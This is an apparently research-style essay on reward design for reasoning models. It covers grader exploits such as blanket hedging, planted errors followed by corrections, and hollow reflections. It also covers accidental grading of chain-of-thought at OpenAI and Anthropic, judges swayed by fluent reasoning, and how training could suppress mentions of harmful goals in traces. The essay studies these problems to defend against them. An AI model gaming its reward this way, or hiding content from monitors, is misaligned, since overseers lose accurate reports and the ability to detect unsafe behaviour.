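Any rule that protects guesses or corrections encourages the policy to add them just to raise its score. The simplest exploit is to hedge almost everything. Suppose a grader exempts hedged statements and rewards the share of the remaining ones that are true. A trace with ten firm statements, nine of them true, scores 0.9. If the policy puts "possibly" before every statement except the one it is most confident in, its expected score is close to 1, but a reader can no longer tell which statements are well supported. An atomic-fact reward that excludes speculation can be exploited this way.

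Adding up the scores for each statement gives the policy less reason to hedge. With +1 for a true statement, −1 for a false one and 0 for a hedged one, the ten firm statements earn 8 points, while the heavily hedged version earns at most 1. The usual drawback is that the policy can pad the trace with easy truths. The probability score also discourages excessive hedging, while still grading every statement. If a statement is 90% likely to be true and the policy gives it 60%, the policy loses 0.09 on average by understating its confidence.

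Tracing premises also lets a grader remove the exemption for any guess that the answer relies on. A policy would then gain nothing by hedging every line of its argument, since the answer depends on those lines.

A policy can exploit corrections more deliberately by making an easy mistake in order to fix it. Whether this raises the reward depends on how the grader combines its scores. Suppose right steps score 1 and wrong ones 0. Adding a planted error and its correction to ten right steps lowers the average from 1 to 0.92 but raises the total from 10 to 11. If only the last step counts, the score stays the same.

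A general safeguard is to make the reward for correcting a mistake no larger than the penalty for making it. Simple progress rewards do this automatically. If a planted error lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5 and the correction restores it, the two rewards are −0.3 and +0.3. The safeguard fails if a developer keeps the positive rewards and ignores the negative ones.

SCOPE-RL defines an error differently for training and evaluation, and the definition can determine whether a model gains by planting an error and then correcting it. If a model added a planted error and its correction to the ten-step solution that scored 0.360, the training definition would count the planted step as an error, and the reward would fall to 0.315. The evaluation definition exempts errors that the model explicitly corrects. If the judge then labelled both new steps as useful, the same formula would give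 0.362. That gain is tiny, but GRPO can magnify it into a large advantage in a group where all the answers are right. Liu and colleagues used the exemption only for evaluation, where no policy could exploit it.

A policy may also write corrections that are hollow, such as a "wait" followed by nothing, or a complaint about a step that was right. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, designed a reward against this. A judge such as GPT-4o scores each trace from 0 to 10 on five principles, in order of importance:

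1. The reflection must judge the earlier step correctly, without inventing errors or approving real ones.
2. It must offer a correction or a specific next step, not only a complaint.
3. It must identify exactly where the error lies.
4. It must do real checking, such as deriving a formula again.
5. It must add something new and not repeat earlier text.

Before this stage, the team trained each model on critiques of its own solutions, keeping only those that ended in a right answer. Some of the solutions were already right, so the training data also included critiques that correctly concluded nothing needed fixing.

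For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the critiques raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 60.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.1%. On AIME 2025 the three figures were 39.4%, 45.4% and 48.1%. Wang and colleagues report that the model needs a reward for the answer as well as the reflection score to learn real self-correction. The main comparison has no run with the answer reward alone, so it doesn't show how much the reflection score added.

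Their measure of reflection is also weak. It is the share of reflective phrases that occur in traces with right answers. This share rose from 0.38 to 0.54 on average across four benchmarks, but it would rise with accuracy even if the reflections stayed the same.

The five principles protect well against hollow corrections but much less well against planted errors. A policy that writes a false step, locates the mistake precisely and derives the right result again satisfies at least the first four principles. To discourage this, the grader has to penalise the original mistake as well as reward the repair, and it must still recognise when the supposed mistake was only a guess.

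## Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to base the reward on the final response alone, because a grader that never receives the trace can't misread a guess in it. Traces that reach the right answer through guesses and corrections then get the same reward as traces that go straight to it, so training no longer selects against guesses. Correcting a mistake still raises the expected reward whenever it makes a right answer more likely, while deliberately planting one adds no reward.

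Keeping the reasoning out of the reward also matters for safety, because penalising what a model writes there may teach it to write something else, and overseers would then learn less from the trace.

The policy protects only the trace. A grader still has to score the final response, and a language model can mark a response down for saying "probably", as the smaller Llama judge did in the EMBER tests. Training on responses might also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. A grader that penalised hedged responses could then make the traces less hedged without reading them, although this is a conjecture.

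### What developers do

DeepSeek kept the content of the reasoning out of the reward for R1-Zero, but the harmlessness score for the full R1 also covered the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, initial guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks every frontier reinforcement learning run should have. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines, and their publication doesn't show that every training run follows them.

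Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures (CoT is short for chain of thought). A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's traces to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training.

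### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI found its own cases by checking past training runs with a system that automatically detects when training grades the reasoning. Some graders for recent models had received the reasoning traces. These graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the outputs sampled in training).

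OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had damaged the models' *monitorability*. It defines this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Redwood's staff read a draft of the findings and discussed it with OpenAI. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence:

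- Graders that received the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the latter agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put training pressure on traces, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

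The experiments are the most relevant evidence on misread guesses, because one of the properties was how confident the trace sounds. A grader that marks down hedges would push the policy towards sounding more confident. A small amount of such pressure doesn't seem to change a model much, but a reward that grades every trace throughout training applies far more of it.

Redwood calls the grader comparison and the monitorability scores "moderately strong" evidence against important damage, because a very large effect would have shown up in them. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused.

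The main reservation is that the grader comparison could have missed a small effect. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison couldn't rule out that the trace changed 1% of the verdicts. That would be only 1% of 1.5% of the trajectories, but if the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, those trajectories would contain up to 1.5 billion tokens. This could be more reinforcement learning than most research on the question has used.

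A rare kind of content could also disappear without affecting the monitorability score. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those mentions. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind. He also notes that some of OpenAI's assurances rely on evidence it hasn't shared.

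Guesses and corrections are much more common than confessions of harmful goals, so a bias against guesses and corrections should be easier to detect. But an overall agreement rate could hide a bias that affects only traces with corrections. Redwood's estimate also assumes that a small change in the reward causes a proportionally small change in the policy. This assumption can fail under GRPO, which turns a tiny deduction into a full-sized advantage when the rewards in a group would otherwise tie.

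Redwood warns against focusing too much on this one fault. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier models, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewards for the final response can also change the trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. Better base models also solve more problems without writing out reasoning. Keeping the trace out of the reward therefore removes one pressure on it but doesn't guarantee that it stays informative.

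### Judges swayed by fluent reasoning

Besides marking down sound reasoning, a judge can be persuaded by reasoning to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested judges on factual and mathematical questions, with and without the reasoning for each answer. Weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they received the reasoning. Stronger judges were more selective, and in some cases the reasoning made their verdicts more accurate. Both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning affected the verdicts.

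Monitors can also miss more violations when they receive the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

A policy that trains against a weak judge could therefore raise its reward by dropping its hedges and arguing fluently for whatever answer it has. Withholding the trace from the judge removes the reward for doing either in the trace, although the policy can still write a persuasive final response. With a strong judge, withholding the trace also discards useful evidence, and this loss grows as judges improve.

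### What answer-only rewards teach

Rewards based only on the final answer also reinforce lucky guesses, which could explain some of the flawed solutions that researchers have found with right answers. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how serious the problem is.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. They then measured whether the model's answers depended on its reasoning. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after k tokens and makes the model answer at once:

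CIR = [JS(p_1, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T

Here p_k is the probability the model assigns to its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the full trace of T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 90% throughout the trace, CIR is 0. If it is 10% for the first half and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.27, with base-2 logarithms.

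Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can follow the trace without the question. A program deletes the answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had mostly settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

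Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer the same questions without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models were about five points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another team had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems by rewarding right answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of K sampled answers is right. As K grows, the base model catches up with the trained one and can overtake it. Wen and colleagues attribute this partly to luck,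 since a model that tries often enough can guess a simple answer.

CoT-Pass@K counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at K = 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two other mathematics sets, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

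They also show mathematically why an answer-only reward can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. If α is greater than β, GRPO gives correct reasoning a positive advantage on average and incorrect reasoning a negative one. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and 30% of traces have correct reasoning, the average reward is 0.41, and the average advantage is about +1.0 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for incorrect reasoning.

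In this example, however, any trace with a right answer gets an advantage of +1.2, no matter how bad its reasoning is. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and looked at questions the policy had learned to answer correctly almost every time. For the median question, the judge still found errors in about 30% of the traces with right answers. Answer-only training can't remove these flaws, because all advantages are zero once every output in a group is right.

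The 30% figure may be too high if the judge counted some corrected guesses as errors, or too low if it missed real errors. Wen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. They fine-tuned the original model on traces from successive stages of the training, and traces from later stages generally led to better AIME scores, even among traces the judge had marked as incorrect. Many of the marked errors may therefore have been harmless, but the experiment doesn't separate corrected errors from the rest.

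The two papers don't measure the same thing, as three imaginary traces show:

| Trace | CIR | SR | Correct reasoning for CoT-Pass@K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound derivation that the model writes after settling on its answer | Low | 1 | Yes |
| A vague plan that changes the model's answer | High | Probably 0 | Probably not |
| A false argument that leads both model and reader to the right answer | High | 1 | No |

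The results are compatible. If CIR is 0, the answer doesn't depend on the trace, so a right answer is equally likely after correct and incorrect reasoning (α = β). In that case, by Wen and colleagues' argument, rewarding the answer puts no pressure on the model to reason correctly. Yu and colleagues' low-CIR tasks come close to this case. On hard competition problems, a model presumably can't get far without working through the steps, so rewarding the answer also favours better reasoning. The difference in model size may matter too.

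Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first leaves the reward unchanged and fine-tunes the model on a few traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, 64 traces raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. The larger sets of traces also improved accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. But the stronger model was told to explain each solution as if to a student, so its traces probably contained few guesses, and a policy that imitates them may also write fewer.

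The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward, and improving one measure generally improved the other. This makes the reward depend on the trace again, but neither measure involves judging whether a statement is true, so neither can directly count a guess as a false claim.

CIR has a different bias. It gives a low score to a trace that opens with the right answer and then confirms it, because the answer is likely from the start, and a high score to one that opens with a wrong guess and corrects it near the end. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding wrong guesses and correcting them later. Yu and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and they found that the added rewards produced more of the intermediate steps a task needs.

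### When nobody can check the answer

Answer-only rewards work best when a program can check the answer and a guess is unlikely to be right. Code is a good case, because code that passes its tests is rarely a lucky guess. A mathematical proof is harder, because the argument is the answer. An essay or a research plan has no answer key, so the reward has to come from a judge's opinion of the response.

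An unreliable judge weakens the pressure towards correct reasoning. If its rates of false acceptance (a) and false rejection (b) don't depend on the reasoning behind a response, the factor from Cai and colleagues' analysis applies here too, and the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect reasoning is

(α − β) × (1 − a − b)

With α at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the difference is 0.7 for a perfect judge. It falls to 0.42 if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, and to 0.21 if polished writing then raises a to 0.6.

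Giving the judge the trace might reduce these errors or increase them. Based on Tu and colleagues' evidence, a strong judge may become more accurate, while a weak one will accept more bad responses. Either judge could also mistake a guess in the trace for a false claim. Without the trace, the judge can't make that mistake, but it has less evidence about whether a persuasive response has any basis.

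A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by requiring the final response to contain its own support, such as a proof, a calculation or a list of sources. The judge then grades that support without seeing the trace. This is fairer to the policy, because it can guess while it works and has to support only what it finally asserts. But the support in the response may not be what led the model to its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, for example, models often acknowledged misleading hints only in their thinking. A developer can look for such omissions by reading the traces, but penalising the policy for omissions found this way would bring the reasoning back into the reward.
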